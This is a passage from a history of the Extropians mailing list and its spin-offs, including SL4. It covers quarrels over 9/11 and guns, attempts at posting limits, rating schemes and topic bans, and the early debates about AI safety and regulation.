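The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave members something far more painful to disagree about. Four days later, Burch asked those calling for war to calm down and do their chest-thumping elsewhere. He also asked subscribers outside the United States to understand how strong feelings were there. In *META: Blood Lust and Reason*, on 17 September, Burch agreed with Newstrom that the discussion had been poor. He said he was not surprised, because most subscribers were technical people, many were young, and many had read a lot of science fiction, in which writers use radical plot devices casually. He said he would personally forgive anything idiotic anyone had written that week, and noted that a forum of people deeply read in military history had also needed days to return to its usual standard.

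Rogers was less forgiving. He thought many people now came to the list for company, and that people in a social mood argue less rigorously, which lowers the quality of discussion and causes flame wars. Samantha Atkins had told him that members were upset people trying to make sense of events, as well as extropians. She expected the aftermath to bring surveillance and software restrictions that would directly affect their work. Rogers agreed that those were real issues but did not see what they had to do with fighting the Taliban.

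By November the main quarrel was between Atkins and John Clark, over the war in Afghanistan. She criticised the American campaign and kept returning to past wrongs in American foreign policy. Clark found her criticism repugnant and insulted her personally. Burch (2001), in *The War on the List (herein of the "Afghanistan" threads)*, agreed with Clark on almost every specific point and thought some of Atkins's views dangerous. But he told Clark that he had gone too far, because the list's rules had to forbid personal attacks on subscribers.

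Burch said these arguments had made him angry at messages from Amara Graps, a member he had long admired, because he could not understand how somebody so intelligent could be so wrong. He believed such disagreements were worse between people who liked each other. This was a particular problem on a list where many members had been friends for years.

In the same message he mentioned that he had barely taken part since September. The attacks had destroyed a large client's main American office, so he had to replan the rest of his year's work. He had also begun studying Islam and was spending more time with his wife and friends. This experienced contributor had therefore largely withdrawn because of the attacks themselves, before the list's quarrel about them could drive him away.

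### Sandberg's model of noisy and quiet lists

A month before the attacks, Sandberg had suggested that the list's quarrels might help to explain its long life. His message of 6 August 2001, *Re: comparisons with other lists* (Sandberg, 2001), describes a noisy list with a lot of junk and strong words along with some good posts. People who can stand the mixture stay, and people who get too upset leave, whether or not they have a good reason. Eventually those who remain are used to it, and another fight about guns or race is nothing unusual to them. He compared this to self-organised criticality in physics, which is usually illustrated with a sandpile. Falling grains cause slides of every size, but the pile keeps roughly the same shape.

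Members of a quiet list, where people nearly always stick to the subject, have no experience with contentious issues, so when one appears it may drive out key members, and the list can die. Sandberg's example was omega, a Swedish transhumanist list that its first serious flame war "practically broke". He thought the danger was smaller where members cared strongly about the list's culture, since they would hold back to preserve it.

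Jones replied by describing his other mailing lists, which only partly fit the model. A chess list had erupted over a message announcing the first black grandmaster. On a list about prime numbers, members celebrating a discovery made puns for days, then stopped when others politely asked them to. This was a weak test of the model because nobody was angry. Jones had left a motorcycle list because reading it was painful, and he found a list about wearable computers rather boring. He spent more time on the Extropians list than on all the others combined.

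For most of 1993 the Extropians list was busier than Cypherpunks and full of worry about noise, and then it went quiet. This history is a harder test of Sandberg's view that noisy lists are alive, which Tim May shared. *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (May, 1996) compares busy, quarrelsome lists to crowded bars and polite, quiet ones to empty bars. May, a Cypherpunks regular, had been a very active Extropian, but he and Metzger had both left by early 1994, for reasons May did not give. By January 1996 he was hearing that the list carried less than one message a day.

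That last figure is hearsay, though the traffic report from the spring of 1994 also shows a very quiet list. The subscription fee that Kennedy mentioned may also have kept people away in those years. Even so, the episode suggests that a noisy list can collapse without a flame war causing it, if a few people write much of it and some of them stop.

Sandberg's model explains how the list could quarrel for a decade and still carry 55 or 60 posts a day in 2002, but it explains much less about the quality of the discussion that survived. Tolerating a fight is a different skill from arguing well, and people who have one may even be less likely to have the other. Bad posts take time from anyone who reads a whole thread before answering, but they hardly affect someone who fires off a reply. In *Re: Mailing List Quality*, Hanson (1996) noted that everyone had to spend time deleting poor posts, that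 uncivil ones did more harm, and that many posters were not reading what others had written on the same topic. He quoted Peter Voss, who was about to unsubscribe because even scanning forty messages a day was not worth it. Voss complained of insults, irrationality and "shooting from the hip".

If Voss was typical, the list's toughness drove away its most careful members, though this is an inference that nobody on the list measured. Sandberg is a counterexample. He argued carefully but stayed because, for him, the few great posts outweighed the others. Rogers also fits the model poorly, because he was not especially upset and didn't mind the volume of email. He left because he was busy and bored, and a list can lose members one at a time for those reasons even if it is nearly immune to flame wars.

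### What the best-known members said about leaving

Eliezer Yudkowsky announced his departure on 9 February 1997. In *Goodbye 5* (Yudkowsky, 1997) he said he was leaving because the list had been taking up all his working time. He had written more than 100 pages of explanatory posts. He also thanked the other members for arguments he had not already heard. Without them, he wrote, he would have had only "nontechnical appeals to intuition" to offer when people asked why superhuman minds would not squash humans like bugs.

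Yudkowsky was one of several contributors who left around the same time. In *Goodbye 5++*, Burkhead (1997) counted at least five people, including himself, who had left before Yudkowsky, and wrote that he had been watching the "leaving-the-list meme" run its course. But Yudkowsky was back by the following year and argued with Vinge and Hanson about the singularity. Michael Butler, another of Burkhead's five, took part in the list's 2001 quarrel about guns, and Metzger had also returned by then. A farewell message is therefore rather poor evidence that someone left permanently, though it is good evidence of how he felt that week.

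Yudkowsky's later remarks concern other people's reasons for leaving. In June 1999, after More and Burch had moved to restrain an earlier argument about guns, he wrote that transhumanist ideas were becoming better known and bringing in people who did not know the basics. He was glad to explain the basics but did not want to argue about them. On 14 April 2002, in *Re: POLITICS + POSTHUMAN FUTURES*, he argued for moderation and expressed the fear that irrelevant posts might eventually drive away "the real posters". He wrote that this would mean the list was sick, not that extropy was dead. He was still posting there eight months later.

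Hanson's 1996 comments were about quality, and he did not give them as a reason for posting less. No dated statement has been found from Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney or Wei Dai explaining why they wrote less. An unsigned message of 29 May 2000, *Re: Apology*, lists Bostrom among 17 people who were active in the archive from two years earlier but had not posted in the past month. Hundreds of people might post in any span of weeks, so 17 is a small number. Bostrom had by then helped found the World Transhumanist Association, where he could pursue the same interests, and it is reasonable to guess that this took some of his time. The sender drew no such conclusion. He or she pointed out that people on a mailing list can see who is talking but not who is listening, and that somebody who stops posting may have lost interest, become depressed, or decided to read for a while without saying much.

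## Posting limits, ratings and separate lists

By 1993 the people running the Extropians list were already trying to reduce its noise. May recalled that they introduced ratings for posters and individual posts, and tried to set quotas on how much one person could write. He thought all these measures had failed and done more harm than the noise, but he did not explain what had gone wrong.

Burch gave part of the explanation in February 1999. The original list ran on custom software that needed more upkeep than part-time volunteers could give it. Disputes under the list's private legal code also needed arbiters who could act promptly, and few people had the time. The list had switched to an off-the-shelf program because it could quickly lose cohesion if a software fault took even a couple of days to repair. Burch was willing to try collaborative filtering, in which readers' ratings help others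 decide what to read, but only if somebody could guarantee to maintain it. The Institute was running the list on donated server space with very little labour, so any remedy had to require almost no money or work.

### The daily limit

In January 1999 Daniel Ust proposed a maximum of three posts per person per day and a cap on length. He expected this to make people who commented on everything choose more carefully. He repeated the proposal in June, this time setting the length cap at 5K, or roughly 800 words, and argued that the rules would not censor anyone because they did not mention content. He also wanted somebody to approve new subscriptions so that people could not get round the limit by subscribing twice.

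A subscriber called Samael had already objected that on a good day he might want to answer posts about Dyson, singularities and new methods of uploading, and would have to pick one. If he posted in the morning, he might be unable to answer a reply that arrived later. Ust agreed that this would happen, and told him he could have trimmed a few words from his message. This didn't really answer the objection, since a serious argument about uploading can need as many replies in a day as a quarrel about guns.

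The Institute eventually set the limit at eight posts a day, which was in force by March 2002. E. Shaun Russell, who had administered the list since October 2000, explained the reason in May 2002. One person had been posting up to 25 messages a day, and others had regularly reached the high teens or low twenties. The list averaged 69 posts a day in 2001, so 25 messages would have been more than a third of an average day's posts. Russell compared such heavy posting to a conference where one or two people stand up and talk for hours.

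He judged the limit by how many people were taking part. His impression was that about thirty people now posted on any given day, up from as few as five in the past. Five must have been an extreme case, since at the usual volume each of them would have had to write a dozen messages or more. But thirty people posting eight times each could still send 240 messages a day, so the limit could do little to reduce the total. It also applied regardless of topic, whether people were writing about the Taliban or uploading.

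Members counted each other's posts by hand. In March 2002 Michael Butler published a tally for one subscriber, Richard Steven Hack. Hack had sent 73 messages on the 17 dates listed, an average of just over four a day, but he had sent ten, ten and eleven on three consecutive days. Butler was not sure whether "a day" meant the date at the sender's location or any period of 24 hours. Dave Sill replied that the software should enforce a hard limit, and that if it did not, only administrators should point out violations, and only in private.

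The argument resumed in May. Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer and longtime member, defended the limit, saying that people who post a lot often post "fluff" and that a limit makes them think harder about which comments matter. He admitted that it was a poor measure of quality but thought it better than none. Dossy, a newer subscriber, did not see what problem the limit solved. Since late 2000 he had belonged to another list that carried 50 to 100 messages a day without moderation, and he read about 95% of them. When someone there said that a conversation was off-topic, people usually took it off the list or returned to the subject.

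His message counts for November 2001 to February 2002 support the comparison, with about 7,250 on the Extropians list and 6,718 on the other. He would not name the other list, so nobody could check the quality of its conversation. If he was right about it, 60 messages a day need not make a list unreadable, provided that members accept reminders about the subject, but Extropians often disputed what the subject was.

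Vita-More told him that most extropians had jobs, families and other commitments, and preferred quality to quantity. Charlie Stross, a British science-fiction writer, also supported the limit. He had time to look at the list only every few days, and by then there were hundreds of new messages and he had lost track of the threads. The limit had not solved this problem, because at 55 messages a day, someone who stayed away for four days still came back to 220.

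### Ratings and relevance labels

Ratings and labels were meant to help readers skip unwanted messages without stopping anyone from posting. In June 1999 Timothy Bates argued that moderating the list would be too much work and suggested adding more information to each message's header so that readers could filter their own mail.

The most developed attempt was a web forum that displayed the list's messages as threads. David McFadzean, who had managed the list in the 1990s, provided it through a company called Javien. In April 2001 Brian Atkins told subscribers that it would soon include a reputation and ranking system. Atkins doubted that the system would help much, because using it would be voluntary. He expected the people he was complaining about to ignore their scores or be proud of low ones.

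Spike Jones was more enthusiastic. He remembered that a chess-playing member called Sasha had suggested reputation ratings years earlier, and proposed something like the Elo system, which raises or lowers a chess player's rating after each game according to the result and the opponent's strength. Each reader would rate every poster from −2, for someone whose messages they automatically deleted, to 5, for someone whose every post they read. Jones was tired and stopped before explaining how to combine the numbers, which was the difficult part because mailing-list posts, unlike chess games, have no result. A person's score is also only a rough guide to any particular message, since the same person can write very different posts, as Jones did with his puns and engineering calculations.

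By October the Javien forum was working, at least for reading. Bradbury, who had given up receiving the list by email, liked how it showed the course of a conversation. He could not make the rating functions work, and he doubted that enough people used the forum for ratings to be useful anyway. On December 31, 2002, a subscriber who had found his own posts there through Google asked who "these guys" were. Astralos explained that the Institute's official page of email lists had linked to the forum for only two months because the Institute had previously been using an outdated version of the page.

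On 6 October 2001, a few hours after Sandberg published his count of off-topic posts, Mark Walker proposed a rating system that needed no new software. Everybody would put an "E-value" from 0 to 10 in the subject line to show how extropian the message was. News that Bill Gates had given ten billion dollars to an extropian foundation might be labelled "Donation (E10)", and a discussion of how many guns Charlton Heston owned would be "Heston (E0)". Sandberg's nine clearly extropian posts would score between 7 and 10, his 22 somewhat related ones between 4 and 7, and the rest lower.

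The obvious weakness is that writers would grade their own posts. Walker thought readers would soon learn whose grades to trust, and would discount anyone who rated all his posts highly. He also proposed a web page of old messages with agreed scores and explanations to guide newcomers. He hoped that having to choose a number would make people think about whether a post was worth sending. The ratings would also help him when he came back from a week away to 800 messages.

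Sandberg liked the idea but expected people to reply without changing the number, so a thread that began with Gates's donation could end with Heston's guns and still be labeled E10. The numbers also caused a technical problem on the Javien forum, which grouped messages by subject line. Walker had titled his reply "Re: Meta: List Focus (E9)", and Bradbury complained that the forum had not placed it with the rest of the conversation. Changing the number whenever the discussion drifted, as Walker wanted, would have kept breaking up threads for forum readers.

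Walker accepted that many people would not comply, but thought the labels would be useful even if only a few regulars with good judgment adopted them. He wrote this ten hours after making the proposal, in a message whose subject line, "Re: META: List Focus", had no E-value. The subject lines of the 2002 disputes over posting limits have no E-values either.

### Banning a subject

Jones made a simpler suggestion, a week without politics. He also proposed a voluntary pause in wisecracks, having named himself as one of the worst offenders. Sandberg replied that ideally the ban would cover only political discussions with no extropian content. That would have been fairer, but somebody would have had to decide which posts qualified.

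The list had tried a stricter ban two years earlier. Burch declared guns off-topic for two weeks from 12 June 1999. Members were not to continue an existing gun thread, start a new one or bring guns into another conversation, and Max More gave Burch the power to suspend people who ignored the ruling. Yudkowsky wanted the reasons stated in general terms so that the officers could quickly apply the same ruling to other subjects. On 15 June, Newstrom quoted the text of the ban in a thread still titled "Yeah, guns and gun (especially directed to Joe and Mike)".

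The ban could give readers a rest, but guns were a major subject again by autumn 2000. The Institute was reluctant to add more rules of this kind. In November 2001, a subscriber complained that the owners were letting insults ruin the list's reputation. Russell (2001), in *List Rules Part 1*, called the moratorium an exception to a policy of leaving people alone and wrote that a sort of spontaneous order had always resolved problems in the end. There is no sign that members observed Jones's week, and within about a month of his proposal they were fighting about Afghanistan on the list.

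### Bradbury's wish list

In his message complaining about the Javien forum, Bradbury also described what he wanted. Part of his model was Slashdot, a technology news site where moderators raised or lowered the scores of comments. Slashdot also had headlines to scan and categories that readers could subscribe to or ignore. He wanted to combine these features with Javien's display of conversations and the convenience of email.

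Under his scheme, anyone who joined a conversation would receive all further replies by email until it faded out or they told the system to stop. Each conversation would in effect build its own mailing list from its contributors. The program would also search other conversations for chosen keywords or authors and forward the matching posts. A subscriber could read the site like a newspaper and still follow a few discussions closely, without deleting a hundred messages a day.

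Bradbury knew that the software did not exist and that someone would have to write it. But a subscriber who used the name Reason pointed out that transhumanists already had a site modelled on Slashdot, which he called "transdot". It lacked the email features Bradbury wanted, but it more urgently needed more visitors. Reason urged people to use it so that it would become useful. Ranking works only when enough people read and vote, and until then readers have little reason to visit. Blogs with voting later overcame this problem, but no rating system on or around the Extropians list did.

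Sandberg doubted that any such design would be enough. He told Walker that he enjoyed technical fixes, but that the main problem was social, because socialising was crowding out transhumanism and the list's openness made it harder to stay focused.

### Separate lists for politics

One person could start a new list in an evening. In his February 1999 message, Burch had advised subscribers to consider moving a topic to private email or a "daughter list" before posting the 125th message on it. Services such as OneList had recently made such lists easy to create.

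That June, at the height of the gun quarrel, Newstrom (1999), in *ExI*, proposed a separate list for each major extropian principle. Cryonicists, cyberpunks, gun owners, libertarians, anarchists and tax evaders all shared one list, and he himself had become confused about what was on-topic. Discussion of guns could move to the list on self-direction, while general discussion and announcements would stay on the existing list. Another subscriber preferred a list for all politics, not just guns, because the whole subject bored many people.

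In *Improving the Extropians list* (More, 1999), More wrote that he did not particularly want to show the list to potential extropians, because its excellent content lay under "piles of low value verbiage". Two days later he raised the possibility of shutting it down. A list under another name, where almost anything was allowed, could replace it while the Institute built a set of lists with defined subjects and clear rules. He saw that the subjects would be hard to divide, for example whether nanotechnology, AI and biotechnology should each have a list or share one. He also had no time to set up the lists, because all the time he could give the Institute was going into its next conference.

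At about this time somebody started a list for political argument called exi-freedom, but people still discussed guns on the main list. In one such discussion in October 2000, Brian Williams recommended exi-freedom to Russell Whitaker, a longtime extropian, and said there was a "rousing discussion" there of the legal battle over the Second Amendment. Whitaker had been pleased to see so much discussion of firearms on the main list. He had also copied his message to exi-bay, another extropian list, which was supposed to carry only announcements.

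Ten months later, a participant in the main list's gun argument thanked Mike Lorrey for moving it to its "proper venue on exi-freedom", but he did so at the end of a message arguing for taking guns from dangerous people. The person who replied began by saying that they would keep discussing the subject too, since he evidently thought that was all right. Both could agree that the argument belonged elsewhere, but neither was willing to let the other have the last word in front of the larger audience.

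exi-freedom also developed a quarrel of its own. Whitaker (2001), in *'exi-liberty' list created*, announced on 3 October that he had set up another list, for "hardcore libertarians with extropian leanings". Its subject was tools and technologies for the near future, and most of the recent talk had been about buying guns and training with them. He had not used exi-freedom because its owner, who seemed to be a Republican, sometimes got into long and fruitless political arguments with people Whitaker respected. On exi-liberty, members would discuss what to do and how to do it, and would not have to argue about why.

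This was a sensible way to avoid a tiresome debate, but it gave people who disagreed with Whitaker no reason to leave the main list. When Sandberg made his count two days after the announcement, most posts on the main list were still off-topic. exi-liberty was too new to have made a difference, and the attacks of 11 September had made discussion more political. exi-freedom, however, had existed for a couple of years. It may have drawn some messages away from the main list, but it had not made that list focused.

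More objected to the name exi-liberty but not to Whitaker's plan. "ExI" was the Institute's abbreviation, and the Institute did not sponsor the list. He suggested the name "extropic-libertarians" and added that exi-freedom, also unsponsored, had slipped through and should change its name too. He wrote that if he, Burch and Vita-More wanted a list for extropian scuba divers, they would have to call it "extropians-scuba".

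### Separate lists for chat and news

Bradbury used the same prefix two days later when he proposed exi-social for conversation and exi-news for links and long articles copied from elsewhere. The main list would then move towards what he called hard-core extropic topics. He thought written guidelines and some self-discipline would be enough until better software was available.

Reason supported the idea because he had seen smaller lists work well in other online communities. He wanted the lists divided by interest, with a label in each subject line so that mail programs could sort the messages, and an announcement list that reached everybody. He thought the main list had long since become a junk and social list. He wrote that it still helped to hold the community together, but that "those who get things done tend to use other lists".

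Walker was more reluctant to split up a group that was already small. On the day of Sandberg's count, the Extropians list had carried 31 posts that were at least somewhat relevant, and Walker was fairly sure that the three other transhumanist lists he subscribed to had not carried that many posts in total. He wondered whether the socialising on the Extropians list was part of the reason. May had made a related point in 1996 about Cypherpunks, where most attempts to create sub-lists had failed. He thought it was much easier to filter a busy list than to get a quiet one up to critical mass.

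exi-news had a further drawback. Sandberg had found that many of the most extropian posts were copies of things published elsewhere, so a rule that sent copied articles to another list would have removed some of the main list's best material along with the newspaper clippings.

Neither list seems to have become established. In May 2002 Dossy, a subscriber, asked whether there was a separate, unmoderated list where extropians could chat without worrying about quality. Bradbury had designed exi-social for that purpose, but Dossy had not heard of such a list.

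The World Transhumanist Association's discussion list, wta-talk, covered much the same ground as the Extropians list. In June 2004 More sent extropy-chat his reply to a wta-talk thread, so the same argument appeared on both lists. It concerned whether transhumanists share political and economic views, which members of the old list had argued about for years.

### The everything-list

Some separate lists drew away discussion that the main list needed. The Institute had once run a list called ExI-Essay for well-developed papers, and in 1999 More was thinking of reviving it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that moderation was the only way he knew to keep a list free of politics and pseudoscience. He had been running SL4 on that principle for two years.

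Wei Dai's everything-list predated SL4 and was not a response to noise. When Dai announced it to the Extropians on 15 January 1998, his sample questions included what the set of all possible universes is, how likely a person should think it is that he is in a particular one, and why the future seems more random than the past. He also listed papers by Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark as a basis for discussion. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates his first post there, "basic questions", to 19 January.

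The list drew the kind of discussion that Bradbury said could still bring him back to the Extropians list, such as whether we are living in a simulation. It also attracted good contributors. May, who had been so doubtful about sub-lists, was recommending its members books on topos theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, by July 2002.

Dai also kept posting to the Extropians list, and an exchange from June 2002 shows how a discussion could move from there to the everything-list. He and Hal Finney had been discussing whether it is better to have the same very pleasant experience twice, or to have it once along with a different and slightly less pleasant one. Dai sent the next step of the argument, *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* (Dai, 2002), to both lists. It criticised the assumption that each person should treat himself as picked at random from all observers. Dai objected that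 this made it irrational to prefer variety among the experiences of your copies. He asked people to reply on the everything-list to keep the discussion in one place.

Finney did so about five hours later. Russell Standish, an Australian academic, joined in the next day and found the argument unconvincing. Dai and Finney went on to debate whether the value of separate experiences must simply add up. Five long replies in two weeks would have been a tiny share of the Extropians list's traffic, but Sandberg had found only nine clearly extropian posts on the day he counted. On 27 June Dai withdrew his claim, saying he had probably been using the assumption incorrectly. He sent the retraction to Finney and the everything-list, so anyone who read only the Extropians list would have seen the original claim without the replies or the retraction.

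## SL4, a moderated list for superintelligence

Two years after Dai's everything-list drew discussion of one abstract subject away from the Extropians list, Yudkowsky started SL4, which did the same for superintelligence. Rice's timeline dates SL4's first email to 6 February 2000, five months before the founding of SIAI.

Similar lists existed before SL4. In September 1998, while Vinge and Hanson were arguing about the singularity, a subscriber created superint on OneList to discuss the nature of superintelligence and how somebody might achieve it. The message *Singularity mailing list* quotes his announcement and recommends another list, transtopia, for people who wanted practical ways to survive the singularity. SL4 differed from these mainly in having Yudkowsky, a prolific writer, and a theory about who should join.

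### The scale of future shock

The list took its name from Shock Level Four, the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised. The writer Alvin Toffler had popularised the phrase "future shock" in 1970 for the disorientation people feel when too much changes too quickly. Yudkowsky ranked technologies by how much future shock they were likely to cause, and people by the most extreme technology they could consider calmly.

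| Level | Example | People comfortable at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of everyday life | Most people |
| 1 | Virtual reality | Programmers and early adopters |
| 2 | Medicine that stops people dying of old age | Science-fiction fans |
| 3 | Uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | The singularity | "Singularitarians", who want to bring it about |

Yudkowsky had therefore put the typical Extropian one level below the subject of his new list. The scale came with advice not to explain an idea to someone if it lay more than about one level above what they already accepted. Someone still nervous about virtual reality might listen to a case for longer life but would probably find uploading frightening or absurd.

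The Foresight Institute's notice *yudkowskys scale of future shock levels* recommended the scale to people interested in nanotechnology, the Institute's own subject. It suggested that readers had found their level when the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones "flaky". It said that no level was the correct one and that careful wording could help people move up.

In October 2000 a subscriber to the Extropians list suggested that Extropians and New Agers both scored high on the shock level scale, but that Extropians thought critically. Yudkowsky replied that the scale measured what people could take in stride, not what they knew about. Someone at level two could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He put New Agers at about minus three because pyramids still impressed them. But he admitted that nearly everybody was using the levels to describe what fascinated people,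 and that he should probably revise the document to match.

The two meanings would select different members. Hanson could discuss a hard takeoff calmly while thinking it very unlikely, so under the original meaning he was as well qualified for SL4 as Yudkowsky. If the levels measured fascination, a list named after the highest level would mostly attract people who already believed in it.

In practice, people could tell from the scale what they didn't have to defend. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 to the Extropians as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said that advanced topics were usually preferred to "rehashing the basics". A newcomer who answered an AI design proposal by saying that machines could never think would be raising a point that members expected one another to have settled already. The Extropians list had once had a similar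 convention about natural death and socialised medicine, but SL4 applied it to much stranger assumptions.

### An earlier and stricter list

Ten months before SL4 began, Yudkowsky started a list for Singularitarians and explained why he wanted a narrower forum. He sent the new list's charter to the Extropians on 5 April 1999 in *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999). The charter calls the Extropians list its "original parent" and describes it, at its best, as a group of extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". But Yudkowsky had repeatedly heard complaints that members did not discuss practical matters enough, that none of the people talking had the resources to do anything, and that there were too many low-quality posts.

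The second complaint explains the odd admission policy. Yudkowsky would approve every member himself, looking for time, brains, influence or money, and would adjust the standards according to supply and demand. Since Singularitarians had plenty of brains but little money, he expected to let in "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Enthusiasts with nothing scarce to offer would have to meet the strictest standards for intelligence, manners and staying on topic. He wanted to prevent what he called the nightmare scenario, in which enthusiastic idiots argued with every post until the real Singularitarians left.

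Yudkowsky also limited argument. After someone posted an article, one person could respond and the author could answer, but the exchange had to stop there. Anyone who wanted to continue could go to the Extropians list or write a counter-article of equal quality and wait at least a week. Ethics, philosophy and whether a particular future was desirable were off-topic, and Yudkowsky sent those discussions to the Extropians list.

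The Singularitarian list was for announcing projects and finding investors. Its charter ruled out debate about the singularity itself, which would have excluded most of what later made SL4 interesting. SL4 kept the preference for people who knew the basics but let them argue at length. The charter also shows that in 1999 Yudkowsky was relying on the Extropians list to teach newcomers and host the arguments he did not want on his own list, and was not trying to draw people away from it.

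Yudkowsky still valued the Extropians list in November 2000, nine months after SL4's first message. The Extropy Institute had introduced a temporary approval procedure, which involved asking people for their physical addresses, to keep out newcomers who meant to cause trouble. Yudkowsky predicted that this would kill the list. He thought the list was mainly useful as a place where futurists could find one another, which was the first reason he was still there, and that barriers to entry would destroy that. He wanted moderators who were more willing to use their powers, and somebody to check the first five messages from each new poster.

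This was more consistent than it looks. A list where strangers meet has to be easy to join, but one for continuing a long technical argument can be selective, as long as new members keep coming from the first.

### Moderation in practice

SL4 at first looked much like its parent. Two of its early messages, a copied news article and a sales pitch, would have fitted easily into the Extropians list's August 2000 index. On 12 March 2000 a member forwarded a *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had warned that new technologies could cause something like human extinction. Three weeks later the chief executive of Fact Technologies wrote that he had an answer, which was to extend humanity's control of the universe using the sort of technology his company was developing. He also recommended a telephone answering service with the secretarial competence of "a high-school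 intern". The free host added credit-card advertisements to both messages.

By 2002 Yudkowsky was moderating SL4 more firmly. In his April message to the Extropians list, he described how he had stopped a political discussion on SL4 as soon as it threatened to begin. He referred to himself as the moderator of a list "that shall go unnamed" and replaced the names with asterisks, then conceded that he was not fooling anyone.

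Speaking as moderator, he reminded members that this was "not the Extropians list" and that political issues were inappropriate unless they had direct futuristic content. He then argued, as a personal opinion, that human beings evolved in small tribes and so give factional politics far more attention than it deserves from anyone who could affect the future in better ways. He said that politics has real effects when viewed from outside, but that from inside "it is a sport with teams". Speaking again as moderator, he told members that they could have a favourite team, which might even be the best one for the singularity, but that they should not cheer for it on SL4.

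Yudkowsky separated the two roles, so members could dispute his theory of politics without disputing the ruling. The ruling also dealt with a problem that the Extropians list's remedies had failed to solve, because somebody on SL4 had the job of deciding which political messages were relevant.

He told the Extropians that having no moderator meant "bucketloads of irrelevant crap", which might eventually drive away the people worth reading. Rogers said much the same in his account of the drift a few weeks later, so the warning was reasonable. SL4 is weaker evidence that moderation would have helped the Extropians list, because SL4 was small, its members had chosen it for its subject, and one reminder could stop a discussion there. Many members of the Extropians list thought political argument was its purpose.

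Moderation on SL4 sometimes went beyond reminders. Around August 2006, an AI researcher and onetime co-author of Goertzel's was banned from the list. Years later, people were still arguing over how to divide the blame between the researcher and Yudkowsky.

### The same people on both lists

Many people used both lists, and the organisations cooperated. The Extropy Institute lent SL4 a server for its first online chat in February 2002, and the two still shared a machine in late 2004. According to SL4's chat page at that time, there was "considerable overlap" between the people in its room and those in the Extropy Institute's. The page described the room as "sometimes newbie-friendly", unlike the mailing list, but warned that a stranger offering help might not know what the Singularity was.

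Yudkowsky was the clearest example of someone who used both lists. In March 2000, six weeks after SL4 began, he was arguing on the Extropians list with a subscriber called den Otter about how a superintelligence would reason. He apologised for using the word "stupid" so often and explained that he had meant the reasoning of an imaginary superintelligence, not den Otter's. He and Wei Dai were both still using the older list within a year of its replacement. Samantha Atkins and John Clark, who had argued about Afghanistan on the Extropians list in 2001, also posted to SL4.

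It is unclear whether SL4 drew people away from the Extropians list or whether they moved because the list was already failing. SL4 began before the complaints of 2001 and 2002, when traffic on the Extropians list was still rising. But the dissatisfaction that led to SL4 went back to at least 1996.

SL4 may then have made matters worse. In May 2002 Rogers wrote that experienced contributors had disappeared over the previous couple of years, and SL4 had existed for almost exactly that long. Its message numbers give a rough idea of how much discussion it could have absorbed. A message from August 2006 is number 15,895, which implies an average of about seven messages a day since the list began. The numbering isn't entirely reliable, because the April 2000 sales pitch is number 21,261. Somebody may have added the earliest messages to the archive later.

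SL4's seven messages a day were few compared with the Extropians list's 60. But so few of those 60 were clearly extropian that losing three or four good messages about AI would have been noticeable. Nobody knows how many of SL4's messages would otherwise have gone to the older list, and some were probably written only because SL4 existed. The overlap in membership is also evidence against a sudden exodus. It seems more likely that SL4 grew out of an old complaint about noise and then took some of the effort, especially Yudkowsky's, that the Extropians list needed in order to recover.

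In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Worley remembers SL4's founding as a split over shock levels. He had found the Extropians list in the late 1990s, probably through the technology site Slashdot. He recalls that the main subject on SL4 was artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous and eventually convinced Worley.

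Worley wrote more than twenty years after the events and admits to gaps in his memory. He lists Finney, Goertzel, Hanson, More and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler among the big names of the time but isn't sure which of them were on SL4. He recalls that SL4 began to die down after a couple of years, when people moved to online chat. The date of the first chat fits that memory fairly well, but the list was still busy in 2003.

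### Hibbard's objection

In early May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, posted a long criticism of SIAI's guidelines for Friendly AI to SL4 and to another list about general AI. His first objection in *SIAI critique* (Hibbard, 2003) was that SIAI had made a fundamental error by ignoring the importance of the political process in creating safe AI. He quoted a passage in which SIAI doubted that Congress could produce suitable regulations. He also argued, among other things, that SIAI's model of intelligence was inadequate.

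Yudkowsky had replied to both lists by 10 May. Another member defended the guidelines, saying they concerned minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered that a mind can derive values only from other values. Samantha Atkins scorned the idea of leaving such a matter to the general public, writing that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra.

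Goertzel thought the underlying disagreement was between people who found a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected true AI to arrive gradually. Governments would have time to notice problems and pass laws if AI arrived slowly, but not if the takeoff lasted a week. By 26 May the discussion had split into so many threads that Hibbard gathered his answers into a single message, starting from Goertzel's comments.

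The same day, Yudkowsky asked Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said that no advocate of regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard replied on 29 May that he supported regulation because unsafe AI was highly probable without it, not because he was confident he had all the answers about how to regulate.

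Hibbard did not have to produce a statute to justify looking for one, because there can be good reason to think a danger needs a law before anyone has drafted it. But Yudkowsky was right that a call for "regulation" is hard to assess until somebody says what it would forbid.

The exchange shows that a narrow list could sustain a detailed debate. Hibbard cited numbered sections of SIAI's documents, their main author answered him, and they were still discussing the subject three weeks later. The ban on politics did not stop them from discussing AI regulation, because the topic had direct futuristic content. SL4 was also open to critics, at least to one who accepted that superintelligent machines were coming and had written a book about making them safe.

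It also suggests that the discussion lacked lawyers and economists, who might have enjoyed Yudkowsky's challenge because it was a question about how rules work in practice. The Extropians list had spent years on that kind of question in its arguments about guns. The quarrel between Lorrey and Dees was the one people most wanted to escape, yet both men had been more specific about enforcement than Hibbard was about AI.

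SL4 was for people who were comfortable with the idea of a singularity, so those who doubted its premises were bound to post there less. Hanson and Yudkowsky began arguing about the speed of takeoff on the Extropians list, where participants didn't have to accept a singularity, and resumed the argument at length on Overcoming Bias in 2008.

### What a settled membership allowed

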